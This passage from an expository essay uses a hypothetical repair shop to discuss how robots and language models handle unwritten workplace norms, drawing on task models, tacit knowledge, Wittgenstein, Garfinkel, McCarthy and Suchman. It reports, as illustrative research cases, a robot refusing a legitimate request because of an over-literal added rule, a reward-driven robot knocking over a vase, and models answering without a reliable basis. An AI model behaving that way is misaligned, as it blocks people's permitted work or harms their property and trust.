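# Robots working alongside people: unwritten social norms and the limits of explicit task models

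## What an instruction to a robot in a shared workspace leaves out

Human–robot interaction is the study of how people and robots deal with each other. Some robots share a workspace with people, including arms beside an assembly line, carts in hospital corridors, and the humanoid machines that some manufacturers have begun to try on factory floors. These robots have to do their jobs while following many customs that nobody in the building has written down, such as who uses which bench and which tools anyone may borrow. Designers have traditionally controlled robots through an explicit description of the job. Some researchers hold that no such description could cover all the customs, while others expect that rules, floor markings or learning from data can supply what is missing.

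In *Human-Robot Interaction Challenges in the Workplace*, Hoffman, Kshirsagar and Law point out that workplaces have different rules and expectations from homes or public places. They give the example of a robot in a repair workshop, which would have to make sense of the hierarchy there.

### The repair shop

In a hypothetical small shop, a supervisor tells a wheeled robot with a camera and one arm to clear bench 3 and bring the torque wrench to bay 2. Eleven gearbox parts lie in a row on bench 3, and a chair beside the bench has a jacket over its back. One of the shop's two torque wrenches lies on a rubber mat at the end of bench 4, and the other hangs on a board by the far wall. A strip of bare floor runs between bench 3 and the roller door.

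Software has to turn the supervisor's sentence into something a machine can compute with, traditionally a *task model*. ANSI's *Task Model Description CE TASK 1.0* (2008), a standard for consumer electronics, uses the term for any formal description of what people and machines do to complete a task. In robotics it usually means a designer's explicit description of a job's goal, objects and permitted actions, with each action's preconditions and effects. IEEE (2024) has a standard vocabulary for describing robot tasks. *PDDL-ART* (2026) explains that the standard notation for planning problems is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which splits a task into a pair $\langle D, P \rangle$. The domain $D$ holds what stays the same from job to job, including the robot's actions. The problem $P = \langle \mathcal{O}, I, G \rangle$ lists the objects, initial state and goal of a particular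 job.

Somebody has to write all this. In *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (2025), a human expert first chose the properties that the system could represent, then used them to state when each action may run and what it changes. The goal in a model for the repair shop might be that bench 3 is empty and a torque wrench is at bay 2. The model's objects are the eleven parts, the two wrenches, and the places where things can go, and it needs only three actions.

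| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Go to a place | The route is free of obstacles | The robot is at that place |
| Pick up an object | The arm can reach it; the gripper is empty; the object is light enough | The gripper holds the object; the object has left its place |
| Put an object down | The gripper holds it; the arm can reach the place; the place has room | The object is at that place; the gripper is empty |

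The *planner* is the part of a robot system that chooses a sequence of actions, or *plan*, before the robot acts. Here it finds one easily. The robot drives to bench 3 and lifts the parts one at a time, setting four on the seat of the chair, where there is room, and the other seven on the bare floor. Then it drives to the nearer wrench, takes it off the mat and leaves it at bay 2. Each step's preconditions were met, and both parts of the goal are now true.

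The mechanics are furious because the row of parts belonged to an unfinished job. Somebody had set them down in the order they came off, so as to put them back in reverse, and that order is now gone. In *The Intelligent Use of Space*, Kirsh (1995) studied videos of people cooking, packing and assembling things, and argued that experts arrange objects partly to keep track of where they are in a job. Short-order cooks, for instance, left a knife or fork next to the ingredient they would need next. Kirsh also suspected that novices may not notice the information an expert has stored this way.

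The wrench on the mat was a mechanic's personal tool. The jacket was a *marker*, an object that someone leaves to show that a place is taken. Its owner will come back to find oily bearings on the seat. The mechanics keep the strip of floor clear by habit so that they can roll an engine in from the door, but no painted line marks it.

Kirsh distinguishes constraints, which limit what a person can physically do, from cues, which impose no physical limit and work only on a person who notices them and knows what they are for. A wedge under a door is a constraint, while a roll of film left by the doorway as a reminder to get it developed is a cue. The weight, reach, room and obstacle preconditions in the table all concern constraints. The jacket, the mat, the row of parts and the bare floor are cues, and the model has no way to represent them.

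The repair-shop problem also affects robots with less crude task models. Many recent systems use a *vision-language model* as the planner, an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text, including commands to a robot. Such a model has been trained on a great deal of writing about jackets on chairs, but it can still reach a goal while breaking a norm. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested models in 550 simulated scenes where a robot could reach an ordinary goal with or without breaking an unstated norm, and scored the two separately. With no hint about the norm, three models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials and kept the norm in 24.7%. Every scene had a norm at stake, so the figures do not estimate how often a robot would give offence in an ordinary shop, and newer models have since come out.

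### Norms, conventions and permissions

A *social norm* is a shared expectation about what people may, must or must not do, backed by approval or disapproval. The disapproval can be as slight as a look. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) adds that a norm may apply only to some people or in some situations, and that it can work even if no one has codified it. *EgoNormia* (2025) calls norms about behaviour in shared surroundings "physical social norms", and all four of the robot's offences violate norms of this kind.

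A *convention* is, more narrowly, a regular way of acting that people follow because others do, when another way would have worked as well, such as driving on the right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) stresses that people can arrive at a convention without any agreement. David Hume's example was two men in a rowing boat who fall into a common stroke. In the shop, treating tools on the board as shared and tools on a mat as private is a convention, because coloured tape on the handles would have worked just as well. Leaving other people's half-finished gearboxes alone is a norm but hardly a convention, since it is difficult to think of an opposite custom that would work.

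A robot that understood what the mechanic was trying to do could work out that the row of parts should stay put. It would still have to find out whether this shop uses mats or tape, because it could not learn that by reasoning about wrenches.

A *local norm* holds in one workplace, team or household and may not hold in the next. Keeping the strip of floor clear is a local norm, and probably also an *emergent norm*, which arises from repeated interactions without anyone deciding on it. Perhaps an engine trolley got stuck behind a crate a few times, and people stopped leaving crates there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* compares norms to a grammar, which a community follows although nobody designed it.

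Two more terms concern things rather than behaviour. An *ownership relation* is the link between a thing or place and the person or group it belongs to. It includes temporary claims, such as the mechanic's claim to a chair during lunch, as well as permanent ones, such as his ownership of a wrench. *Permission* is whether a particular action on a particular thing is allowed. Hume treated ownership as a convention that gives people exclusive rights to use or dispose of certain goods, but a robot with a complete register of owners could still not know what it may pick up. The mechanic may have told everyone to borrow his wrench, which is on the mat. The wrench on the board belongs to the firm and is normally available to everyone, but this week it is waiting for calibration and nobody may touch it.

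### Three claims that are easy to run together

People who doubt that robots can handle these norms tend to switch between three claims. The weakest is that the norms are unstated, a stronger one is that they differ from place to place, and the strongest is that no finite list written in advance could cover them. Evidence for one claim often doesn't support the next.

A robot maker can easily check whether a norm is unstated by reading the handbook and the signs, then asking the mechanics. If the handbook and signs don't mention that the bare floor is for engines, but the mechanics say so at once, the norm was unstated but easy to state. The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, calls this relational tacit knowledge, which is tacit "for no deep reason". People are keeping a secret, or it does not occur to them that the newcomer needs telling. Collins had studied how scientists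 learned to build a new kind of laser, and later concluded that a lot of the builders' tacit knowledge was of this sort. It comes out gradually once somebody asks. So a robot maker can accept that the norms are unstated and send someone to ask about them and write down the answers.

The notebook may not be enough. *Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that people show in what they do but have not stated and may be unable to state. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) was interested in the knowledge people are unable to state. A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to say how, and people can read the mood in a face without being able to list the signs. A mechanic who sees at a glance that a bench is in the middle of a job, and not just messy, may also be unable to explain how. Westra and Andrews also suggest, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that some norms may not exist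 as rules in anyone's mind and are just products of recurring patterns of interaction. If so, interviews would miss those norms, and someone would have to watch people at work to find them.

To show that a norm is local, an observer would have to find the same cue with different meanings in two shops, or move a robot that behaves well in one shop to another and see what happens. Even a very local norm can still be written down. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a test of household robots in simulated homes, distinguishes broadly shared norms from those of a country, a community or a family. One of its simulated weeks is set in a family celebrating Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year, and tests whether the robot follows norms it has been given explicitly. Locality rules out a single list written at the robot factory for every workplace, but each workplace could still have its own list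 if somebody will pay to have it written.

A single blunder can't prove that no list of instructions could ever be enough, because the designer can always add a line afterwards. Suppose the designer adds "do not take tools from mats". The next week, a mechanic lying under a van asks the robot to bring the wrench from the mat, and the robot follows the new line and refuses. The designer now needs to add an exception. A record of such corrections over time would be better evidence. If the shop logs every correction and they stop after a month, the claim looks wrong for that shop. If they continue, and many are exceptions to earlier corrections, the claim looks much more plausible, though still unproved.

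An argument might show, as cases cannot, that rules always leave open something about how to apply them, or that work consists largely of what the anthropologist Lucy Suchman calls *situated action*, action worked out in response to the circumstances of the moment. Collins claims only that collective tacit knowledge, his term for knowledge that rests on the life of a social group, resists being made explicit "as far as we can foresee", and a scientific explanation of the social could change that.

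The strongest claim about unwritten norms is that nobody could list them all. If true, this would count against hand-written task models, but it would not by itself show that learning from data must fail. People learn to ride bicycles without a description of how, and a machine that learns from examples might pick up norms that nobody could write out.

### Why a new employee manages

Nobody hands a new mechanic the list either, and most new mechanics do not scatter gearboxes.

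The new mechanic already has experience with social norms. People pick up the norms of their community from an early age, often without anyone setting out to teach them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The mechanic has seen hundreds of jackets on chairs and expects this shop to have customs, some of them unfamiliar.

The newcomer can also ask, and has some idea whom to ask. In *Getting on board*, Korte and Lin (2013) interviewed newly hired engineers at a large manufacturer about how they became part of their work groups, and concluded that the quality of their relationships with coworkers and managers mattered most. Stanford's business school has described research into why people turn to lower-ranking colleagues to learn a group's norms. One suggested reason is that higher-ranking people can get away with ignoring those norms.

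A robot can also ask questions, and the one in the repair shop plainly should have asked about the gearbox. But in *Why Collaborative Robots Must Be Social (and even Emotional) Actors*, Fischer argues that coordinating everything explicitly would be slow and tiresome. She describes an experiment in which people taught a robotic wheelchair the names of places in an apartment. The wheelchair asked every participant questions, but for some it first announced what it had understood. Those who heard the announcement, three times at most, took the wheelchair to an average of 6 places, compared with 10 for the others, and finished sooner. Fischer's explanation is that announcing success made understanding seem like something that might have failed. The experiment suggests that small differences in a robot's wording can change how people treat it. It isn't evidence against asking questions, since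 both groups heard them.

Newcomers commonly find that coworkers are patient with them at first and that this grace period runs out. In *Support, Undermining, and Newcomer Socialization*, Kammeyer-Mueller, Wanberg and colleagues (2013) followed 264 new employees through 14 rounds of data collection and found that support from coworkers and supervisors declined within the first 90 days. Support is not quite the same as forgiveness, but the decline fits that experience. Coworkers may not give a robot the same grace period, and might keep it away from a second gearbox after it has scattered the first.

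The robot also gains its abilities in a different order from most human newcomers. In *How long are newcomers new in different occupations?*, Capitano, Mishra and colleagues used occupational data and surveys of experts on 35 occupations, and found that newcomers take longer to master their tasks than to understand their role or gain social acceptance. The repair-shop robot can grip, carry and steer on its first morning but lacks nearly everything else. Fischer observes that people treat the abilities they see in a robot as evidence of related ones, especially more basic ones, so they can easily overestimate this robot. A mechanic who watches the arm lift a bearing cleanly off the bench has some reason to expect that the robot won't put it down on the chair.

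## Why written rules do not settle their own application

Suppose that after the gearbox incident, the repair shop's supervisor spends two weeks interviewing the mechanics and gives the robot's designers a two-hundred-line rulebook of the shop's customs. Philosophers, sociologists, computer scientists and economists have argued, for different reasons, that somebody would still have to work out what a given line requires in a particular case. Their arguments have different weak points, and some apply to machines much less than they seem to.

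### Rules for applying rules

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), imagined a teacher who asks a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes the series correctly up to 1000, then continues 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher protests, the pupil answers that he is continuing in the same way. His lessons never went past 1000, so every example he has seen fits "add 2 up to 1000, then 4 up to 2000" as well as it fits what the teacher meant. The teacher can add a rule about what "the same way" means, but the pupil may misinterpret that rule too.

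Suppose a robot's rulebook includes the rule "leave other people's work alone". The designer has to define what counts as work, and adds that a row of parts on a bench counts. Now the designer has to define what counts as a row. If following a rule always required another rule for applying it, nobody could ever start. But people do follow rules, so at some point they must stop interpreting and act. Wittgenstein's example was a signpost. Travellers walk towards the pointed end because they learned to, among people who use signposts that way, though nothing in the signpost's shape forces them to.

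Philosophers still disagree about how much Wittgenstein's argument about rules proves. In a well-known 1982 reading, Saul Kripke took it to mean that nothing about a person considered alone determines which rule he is following, so only a community's agreement can make him right or wrong. Others think Wittgenstein was only rejecting the idea that understanding a rule always means interpreting it.

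A computer escapes the regress as easily as a person does, because its circuits carry out an instruction without looking up another instruction on how to read it. The regress therefore doesn't prove that machines are unable to follow rules, but it does mean that a rulebook works only for a reader who already applies rules in roughly the way its writers do. The odd pupil's answers make sense to him, but he continues differently from everyone else. The shop can find out whether its robot does the same only by testing it on new cases.

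### The unwritten "et cetera"

In *Studies in Ethnomethodology*, the sociologist Harold Garfinkel (1967) studied how much people leave unsaid when they talk. He asked students to write an ordinary conversation on the left of a sheet and what the speakers understood by it on the right. One student had told his wife that their son Dana managed to put a penny in a parking meter that day without help. On the right he explained that Dana was four, that he and Dana were on their way home from nursery school, and that until then the boy had needed lifting to reach the slot. Garfinkel kept asking his students to make the right-hand side clearer and more complete. Eventually they gave up and complained that the task was impossible, because each explanation brought in new things to explain.

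Garfinkel concluded that a common understanding cannot be a measured amount of agreement on certain topics. He thought that agreements and rules carry an unspoken "et cetera" provision, which lets people add a new condition afterwards as if it had been there all along. Suppose two mechanics agree that one may use the other's bench on Fridays. One Friday, half an engine is sitting on it. Both treat it as obvious that the agreement never covered such a case, although neither had mentioned it or thought of it.

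This is a harder problem for the supervisor than a mechanic's forgetfulness. A good interviewer can draw out something the mechanic knows but forgot to mention, but not a condition that nobody has yet had reason to think of.

Extra instructions did not remove the problem in Garfinkel's own research. Two graduate students read a psychiatric clinic's folders and filled in a coding sheet according to written instructions. To decide whether a folder matched an instruction, they relied on what they already knew about how the clinic worked, which was what the coding was supposed to discover. The same chapter, *What is ethnomethodology?*, discusses a similar point about historians' generalisations. A statement about eighteenth-century naval tactics holds only under certain conditions, such as the state of ships' guns, and historians often cannot state those conditions in full.

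Garfinkel's sheet-of-paper exercise was a little unfair, since he could always ask his students for more detail. The repair shop's rulebook only has to prevent most quarrels, not answer every such request. Garfinkel did not measure how often the unwritten "et cetera" causes a quarrel.

### The qualification problem

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, met a similar difficulty while trying to program a machine. In *Circumscription*, he recalled his 1960 proposal for a program that would hold its knowledge as sentences of logic and decide what to do by deducing that it should perform a certain act. To deduce that an act will succeed, the program needs the act's preconditions, and there seemed to be no end to them. For example, crossing a river in a rowing boat requires oars, but the oars must also be unbroken, the rowlocks must be present, and the two must fit each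 other. Anyone can think of another requirement to add. McCarthy called this the *qualification problem*.

John McCarthy illustrated the difficulty of stating every condition with an old puzzle about getting missionaries and cannibals across a river in a small boat. A dunce who is told the puzzle keeps finding loopholes, and even suggests that a sea monster might swallow the boat. Nobody wants to add "there are no sea monsters" to the puzzle, and people can solve it without that line.

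A designer could write that a tool is usable unless something prevents its use:

$$\forall x\,[\,\mathrm{tool}(x) \wedge \neg\,\mathrm{prevented}(x) \rightarrow \mathrm{usable}(x)\,]$$

In ordinary logic this gets the robot nowhere, because it would first have to prove that nothing prevents the use. McCarthy's remedy, circumscription, lets the program conjecture that the only obstacles are those its known facts require. If $A(P)$ stands for everything the program knows involving a property $P$, the conjecture is

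$$A(\Phi) \wedge \forall x\,(\Phi(x) \rightarrow P(x)) \;\rightarrow\; \forall x\,(P(x) \rightarrow \Phi(x)).$$

In words, if some narrower property $\Phi$ would fit all the known facts as well as $P$ does, then $P$ covers nothing beyond $\Phi$. Let $P$ be "prevented", and suppose the robot knows only that the wrench on the board is waiting for calibration. It presumes that only this wrench is prevented from being used and concludes that the other wrench is usable. If it later learns that the other wrench has a cracked handle, it withdraws the conclusion. Ordinary deduction doesn't allow this, because new premises cannot invalidate an existing proof.

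McCarthy used circumscription to reason about whether an act would succeed, but a designer can also use it to reason about whether people would allow the act, by replacing "prevented" with "forbidden". The robot then presumes that it may do anything it knows no reason not to do, so it takes the wrench off the mat, because none of its facts connect mats with owners. Circumscription spares a machine from checking an endless list of possible exceptions before it moves, but it does not help the machine recognise an exception it has no means to represent. The designer could reverse the presumption, so that everything is forbidden unless the robot knows otherwise. That robot would avoid giving offence, but it would need explicit permission even for routine tasks such as sweeping the floor.

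### "Do not take a tool from another person's bench"

Here is one rule from the imaginary rulebook, with the amendments a conscientious supervisor might add as cases came up. Petra and Omar are mechanics.

| The rule so far | The case that breaks it |
|---|---|
| Do not take a tool from another person's bench. | Petra asks the robot to bring the pliers from her bench. |
| ...unless the owner of the bench agrees. | The pliers are Omar's. He lent them to Petra for the morning, and she tells the robot to pass them on to somebody else. |
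| ...unless the owner of the tool agrees. | Omar announced last month that anyone could use his pliers. Today Petra is using them to clamp a hose shut. |
| ...and nobody is using the tool. | A jack starts to slip, and the only bar within reach is the one Petra is working with. |
| ...except in an emergency. | A customer shouts that he is about to miss his ferry and that this is an emergency. |
| ...meaning a danger to a person. | Oil is running towards a drain. Nobody is in danger, and the spanner that would stop it is on Petra's bench. |

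Each of these amendments would prevent a real mistake, but the supervisor now has to explain "agrees", "using" and "danger". Petra is surely still using the pliers if they are clamping a hose while she eats her lunch. If they lie open beside the hose, whether she is using them depends on whether she means to come back to that job. If she has gone home, it may depend on whether the evening shift is going to finish it. A mechanic who wanted the pliers would decide without looking for a rule about evening shifts. She would glance at the state of the job, remember how Petra is about her things, and perhaps borrow the pliers for two minutes and mention it afterwards.

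The supervisor can always end the list with a rule such as "do not take a tool if a sensible mechanic who knew the circumstances would object". This covers all the cases above and any number of others, so the claim that no finite set of rules could cover the norms is not quite true. Laws do the same when they require drivers to take reasonable care. But applying such a rule requires deciding what a sensible mechanic would think, and a robot that could decide this would hardly need the other rules. The narrower claim that no finite list covers the norms for a reader without judgment is more defensible.

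Even that narrower claim does not make a long list useless. Sort the exceptions by how often they arise, and let $p_k$ be the share of occasions that the $k$-th exception decides. The shares cannot add up to more than 1, so the share left over after $n$ lines,

$$T_n = \sum_{k>n} p_k,$$

must shrink towards zero as the list grows, even if the exceptions never run out. If each exception is half as common as the one before, starting at one half, seven lines leave less than 1% of occasions uncovered. If the shares fall off more slowly, as $p_k = 1/(k(k+1))$, the same coverage takes about a hundred lines, and getting down to 0.1% takes about a thousand.

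This is more complicated in a real shop, because customs change while the supervisor is still writing them down, and a slipping jack matters far more than its frequency suggests. The calculation also assumes that the robot can tell which rule applies. Still, it is a reason to expect a rulebook to be quite useful even when everyone knows it is incomplete.

### Receptionists who set a rule aside

The sociologist Don Zimmerman watched people use a rule of this kind in a public assistance office. Applicants in such an office get help only after staff have built a case that they meet a programme's requirements (Zimmerman, 1969, *Record-Keeping and the Intake Process in a Public Welfare Agency*). Zimmerman's *The Practicalities of Rule Use* describes the work of the receptionists, who assigned applicants to caseworkers for interview. They were supposed to take people in order and enter each one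 in the next free cell of an assignment chart.

On one occasion a caseworker's interview ran long, and the next applicant in line for that caseworker faced a long wait while later arrivals went ahead. The chart had helped cause the problem. The receptionist could have followed it and let the applicant wait, but she departed from its order and assigned the applicant to another caseworker. Staff considered this reasonable.

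According to Zimmerman, the receptionists understood the order as a means of getting everybody seen and keeping the day's work moving. When following it to the letter would have defeated that purpose, they suspended it and later went back to the chart, and they did not think this broke the rule in any way that mattered. Colleagues considered a receptionist competent if she could tell which departures they would accept as reasonable. A newcomer who always filled in the next cell, whatever was happening in the waiting room, would have obeyed the rule but done the job badly.

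Zimmerman closely observed one office, so his study does not show how often competent staff suspend rules elsewhere. It is good evidence that they sometimes do, and that they see it as part of following the rule properly. It is weaker evidence that nobody could have written the exception down. Zimmerman described the receptionist's reasons clearly enough afterwards that an office manager could have turned them into an instruction about long waits, although nobody had done so before the snag occurred. Lucy Suchman later made a related argument that plans are resources for action but do not determine it.

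### Polanyi and Collins on tacit knowledge

The receptionist, unlike Polanyi's cyclist, could probably have explained herself if someone had asked. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* points out that Polanyi's slogan, "we can know more than we can tell", is ambiguous. It may mean that people can't tell everything they know at any one time, in which case a patient supervisor could still write it down over time. Or it may mean that some of what they know can never be put into words, and then the supervisor could not record it all.

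Polanyi's own bicycle example shows how much hangs on the difference. A cyclist who starts to tip over steers into the fall, on a curve of radius $r$ that depends on her speed $v$ and her angle of imbalance $\alpha$:

$$r \sim \frac{v^2}{\alpha}$$

The formula balances the sideways acceleration in a curve, $v^2/r$, against the pull of gravity on a leaning bicycle, which is about $g\alpha$ for a small tilt $\alpha$. At 5 metres per second and a tilt of 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, the radius is roughly 25 metres. No cyclist works this out while riding, but Harry Collins noted that a robot with faster reactions than ours might ride by the formula. He concluded that this part of cycling is "not quite so tacit after all".

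In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins (2010) distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. *Relational* tacit knowledge is what people reveal when asked. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals draw on it as they do on the rules of their language. Cycling in traffic also takes collective knowledge, because a cyclist has to understand what other road users expect, which varies from country to country.

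Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, describe one piece of relational knowledge that the laser builders needed. The circuit diagram showed a capacitor joined by a lead to the laser's top electrode. The capacitor was heavy and about the size of a car battery, so people working from the diagram stood it on the bench, and the laser failed. People who had spent time with a group that had a working laser copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the electrode, which kept the lead short and its inductance (its tendency to oppose changes in current) low. Many builders who did this did not know that the length mattered, and scientists explained it only later.

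*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that if nobody knew about the lead, it is hard to see why this counts as knowledge. The builders had copied a design that happened to work. The objection seems fair as philosophy, but a robot maker might find it encouraging, because a robot that copied the mechanics' habit of leaving the strip of floor clear would behave correctly without knowing anything about engines. But it would go wrong when the shop started bringing engines in through a different door.

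Collins insists that the kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together. In his example, a machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but deciding how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable takes collective knowledge. The repair shop has a similar mix. Whose bench is whose and what a rubber mat means are relational knowledge, so someone can tell the robot. Handing over a spanner so that it lands comfortably in a mechanic's palm is partly somatic, and judging that nobody will mind about the pliers today is collective. Much of the content of workplace norms is therefore relational, but applying them to a new case draws on collective knowledge.

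Collins makes the distinction in another way, which Collins and Thorne repeat. A soldier can salute with the same movement every time, but someone who greets a colleague with the same words and gestures every time will soon seem to be joking, hostile or mad. Hanging a wrench on its peg is like saluting, and borrowing one is more like greeting a colleague.

### Living in a society, and language models

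Collins (2024) argues in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* that collective knowledge comes only from living among people. The argument starts from the idea that this knowledge belongs to groups, and that a person takes it on much as a thermometer takes on the temperature of the liquid around it. A society consists of groups within groups. Nearly everyone shares the native language, a moral code and a sense of what counts as clean or dirty, and smaller groups such as plumbers or physicists add their own specialities. A child learns the shared part first, by talking with a family that always calls a rattle a rattle, and school and work come later. Because a group's ways keep changing, and following its rules often includes knowing when to break them, Collins thinks a description taken from outside will always be incomplete and soon be out of date.

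On this account, language models start partway through socialisation. They learn from written text, which children meet only at school. Their training text contains every group's opinions at once, and they have no family to narrow these down. Developers correct the models afterwards, which Collins calls retrospective socialisation.

Collins thinks models have been missing the spoken conversation of a particular group, rather than hands. In the repair shop, that would include the talk at tea break about who left Omar's pliers out in the rain. He holds that long immersion in a group's talk can give a person an understanding that members can't distinguish from their own. He never worked as a gravitational-wave physicist, but after years among them he twice answered test questions convincingly as one.

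Collins and Thorne tried to capture the difference in an experiment. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant chooses one of three boxes, hoping to win a car, and the host then opens another box to reveal a goat. Switching to the remaining box raises the chance of winning the car from 1/3 to 2/3. In April 2025 they gave 20 language models a version in which the players are survivors of an apocalypse, and all 20 advised switching. Collins and Thorne also explained the original puzzle and its solution to people before questioning them, and counted ten replies. All ten raised the possibility that a survivor would rather have the goat.

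This is thin evidence for a large conclusion. Collins and Thorne excluded four other human replies, including a bare "yes" and a bare "no", and the person who answered "yes" may have reasoned just as the models did. The models they tested are long out of date. They also expected later models to pass once people had discussed the riddle in print, and would attribute their success to that discussion, so a pass on this riddle could not count against their conclusion. In 2023 ChatGPT gave the standard answer even when the doors of the boxes were made of glass, a mistake that it later stopped making. Collins then invented a variant with solid doors, in which the goats defecate on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled it perfectly, an awkward result for Collins and Thorne, who call how it did so a puzzle. A better test would give current models new cases and never reuse those cases.

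Collins's group has since extended its list of complaints in *More Problems of Large Language Models in Comparison with Human Knowledge* (2026), by Collins, Thorne, Newbury and Evans. The paper sorts the failures of language models into 13 kinds and traces them mainly to where the models get their information. One complaint, according to Cardiff Metropolitan University's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026), is that the models have a "response imperative", a tendency to answer whether or not they have a reliable basis for doing so. This matters for robots because one with the same tendency would move the gearbox parts when it should have asked about them.

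An anonymous referee told Collins that his 2024 paper was out of date before it appeared, because a newer version of ChatGPT no longer attributed nonexistent books to him. Collins replied that another error would have made his point equally well, and that he wanted to know what mechanism had made the fault disappear. That is a reasonable thing for a scientist to want, though a shop deciding whether to buy a robot could settle for knowing that the fault was gone.

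Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, treats tacit knowledge as a structure that might exist inside a language model and help explain what it does. That is quite different from knowledge that belongs to a society, so Budding and Collins could both be right. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, agree with Collins that it is a mistake to see the models as intelligent agents. But if the models are a technology for passing on what people have thought and written, they should carry many widely shared norms, including the one about jackets on chairs, but be less likely to carry the customs of one repair shop.

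Collins also allowed, in 2024, that machines able to follow speech and recognise objects might acquire something like a child's first socialisation, and Collins and Thorne can imagine placing a model in a group of physicists to learn from their conversation. They think such learning would need structure, as a child's does, and they worry that nobody could control what a model picked up from unlimited speech. So even the best-known sceptic about machines and collective knowledge doesn't claim to have proved that a robot could never acquire it, and his position is closer to recommending that the robot learn as an apprentice does.

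### The robot's objective as an incomplete contract

Economists encountered the problem of unwritten terms in contracts. A complete contract would specify what each party gets for every action in every possible state of the world, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why people rarely write one. For example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 omits exceptions that the parties intend, such as no payment for rotten peas and no delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop. People fail to foresee some events, find others too expensive to write about, and leave out anything that a court could not check. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose because they will know more by the time it matters.

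Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see the same gaps in a robot's *reward function*, the formula that scores each action in each situation. They borrow the example of a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room, then is put to work in a room where a vase of water stands in its path. The reward function gives points for carrying boxes but none for avoiding the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A person whose contract also didn't mention the vase would walk around it, because she understands that the contract has implied terms and expects that if she broke the vase she might have to pay for it, lose her job, damage her reputation or feel ashamed.

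Adding the vase to the formula would not help for long. If the boxes contain equipment that doctors urgently need for injured patients, nobody cares about the vase. If the vase is sacred, and the patients believe that breaking it would anger the gods, they care very much. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore consider writing a community's norms into a machine as impossible as writing a complete contract. They want machines that can predict which actions a community would condemn, whatever its norms happen to be, and that count the condemnation as a cost. A simple way to write the idea is

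$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,p(s,a),$$

where $R$ is the designer's reward for action $a$ in situation $s$, $p$ is the estimated probability that the community would judge the action wrong, and $\lambda$ is how heavily the designer wants that to count. Suppose clearing the row of gearbox parts is worth 10 points and $\lambda$ is 50. If the robot puts the chance of condemnation at 5%, the move still scores 7.5 and it goes ahead. At 30% the score is −5, and it leaves the parts alone.

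The probability concerns the group's views, not just one person's wishes. Petra may not mind if someone borrows her pliers, but the rest of the shop would still think it wrong to take them without asking.

Contract theory also gives a reason for caution about the points a robot earns for clearing benches. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a study of incentives in which a car repair shop pays its mechanics for each completed repair, which gives them a reason to recommend unnecessary repairs. When an employer can measure one part of a job but not another, it may do better to reward the measurable part less. A robot's designer can count cleared benches much more easily than the times the robot offends a mechanic, so it might be wise to give few points for clearing benches.

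The outcome now depends on the estimate $p$. A machine might learn to make this estimate even if nobody can write the norms down. It might learn from text about millions of other workplaces, from observing this one, or from the supervisor's two hundred lines. Some of the most useful evidence would come from the mechanics' complaints, which the robot could collect only after annoying a few people.

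## The photocopier study and the dispute over plans

Zimmerman's receptionists kept to their assignment chart when it helped them get people seen, and departed from it when it got in the way. Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, argued that people treat all plans more or less like this, and that machines which rely on plans therefore run into trouble. She worked at a Xerox research centre in California, and her evidence came from filming people trying to use a photocopier.

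### Two navigators

Suchman opens with a contrast from the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin. A European navigator charts a course before he leaves port and spends the voyage keeping his ship on it. If something unexpected happens, he changes the plan before he responds. A navigator from Truk, a group of Pacific islands now called Chuuk, sets off towards an island without charting a course. He steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of the water on the side of the boat. He can point to the island at any moment, but he can't describe his course.

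Suchman thinks that the European navigator really sails like the Trukese, even though he has a plan. His plan makes him seem the better model for a machine, since a programmer could copy it, but the line on his chart does not specify what to do about each gust. He has to work that out as it comes. She thinks that all action is situated action in this sense, whether or not somebody planned it. She uses the navigators to illustrate this idea, not as evidence for it.

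On this view, a plan is more like a map than a mechanism that produces the action. A mapmaker can leave out most of the ground because the traveller can see it, though the traveller still has to match the map to the hills in front of him. Similarly, "take the torque wrench to bay 2" is a useful instruction because the person who hears it can see the shop. Suchman therefore doesn't regard vagueness as a fault in a plan. A plan has to leave details open because nobody can know in advance everything that will turn up. Afterwards, people describe what they did as if they had followed the plan all along, leaving out the improvising.

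Researchers in artificial intelligence had built robots on the opposite view. Shakey, a robot that the Stanford Research Institute began developing in the mid-1960s, moved objects between rooms. Its planning program, STRIPS, started from the goal and searched for an action that would achieve it, then for actions that would satisfy that action's preconditions, and so on back to the current state of the rooms. A second program tracked Shakey's progress by treating each planned move as completed and adding a margin of error for it. Once the total error was large enough, the program switched on a camera to find out where Shakey was.

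### The copier with an "expert help system"

Xerox had a large photocopier that users complained was too complicated. Suchman spent about 20 hours in offices watching people use it for the first time. They were visibly confused, and so was she, which convinced her that she needed video. She then filmed the same copier with an "expert help system", a computer and screen meant to guide someone who had never used it through any job.

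The system began by asking about the originals and the copies the user wanted. It used the answers to select a plan, which it displayed one instruction at a time. Some plans were complicated. The copier could make two-sided copies automatically only from loose sheets, so someone who wanted two-sided copies of an article in a bound journal had to copy it page by page under a lid called the Bound Document Aid, then feed the loose copies through a document handler on top.

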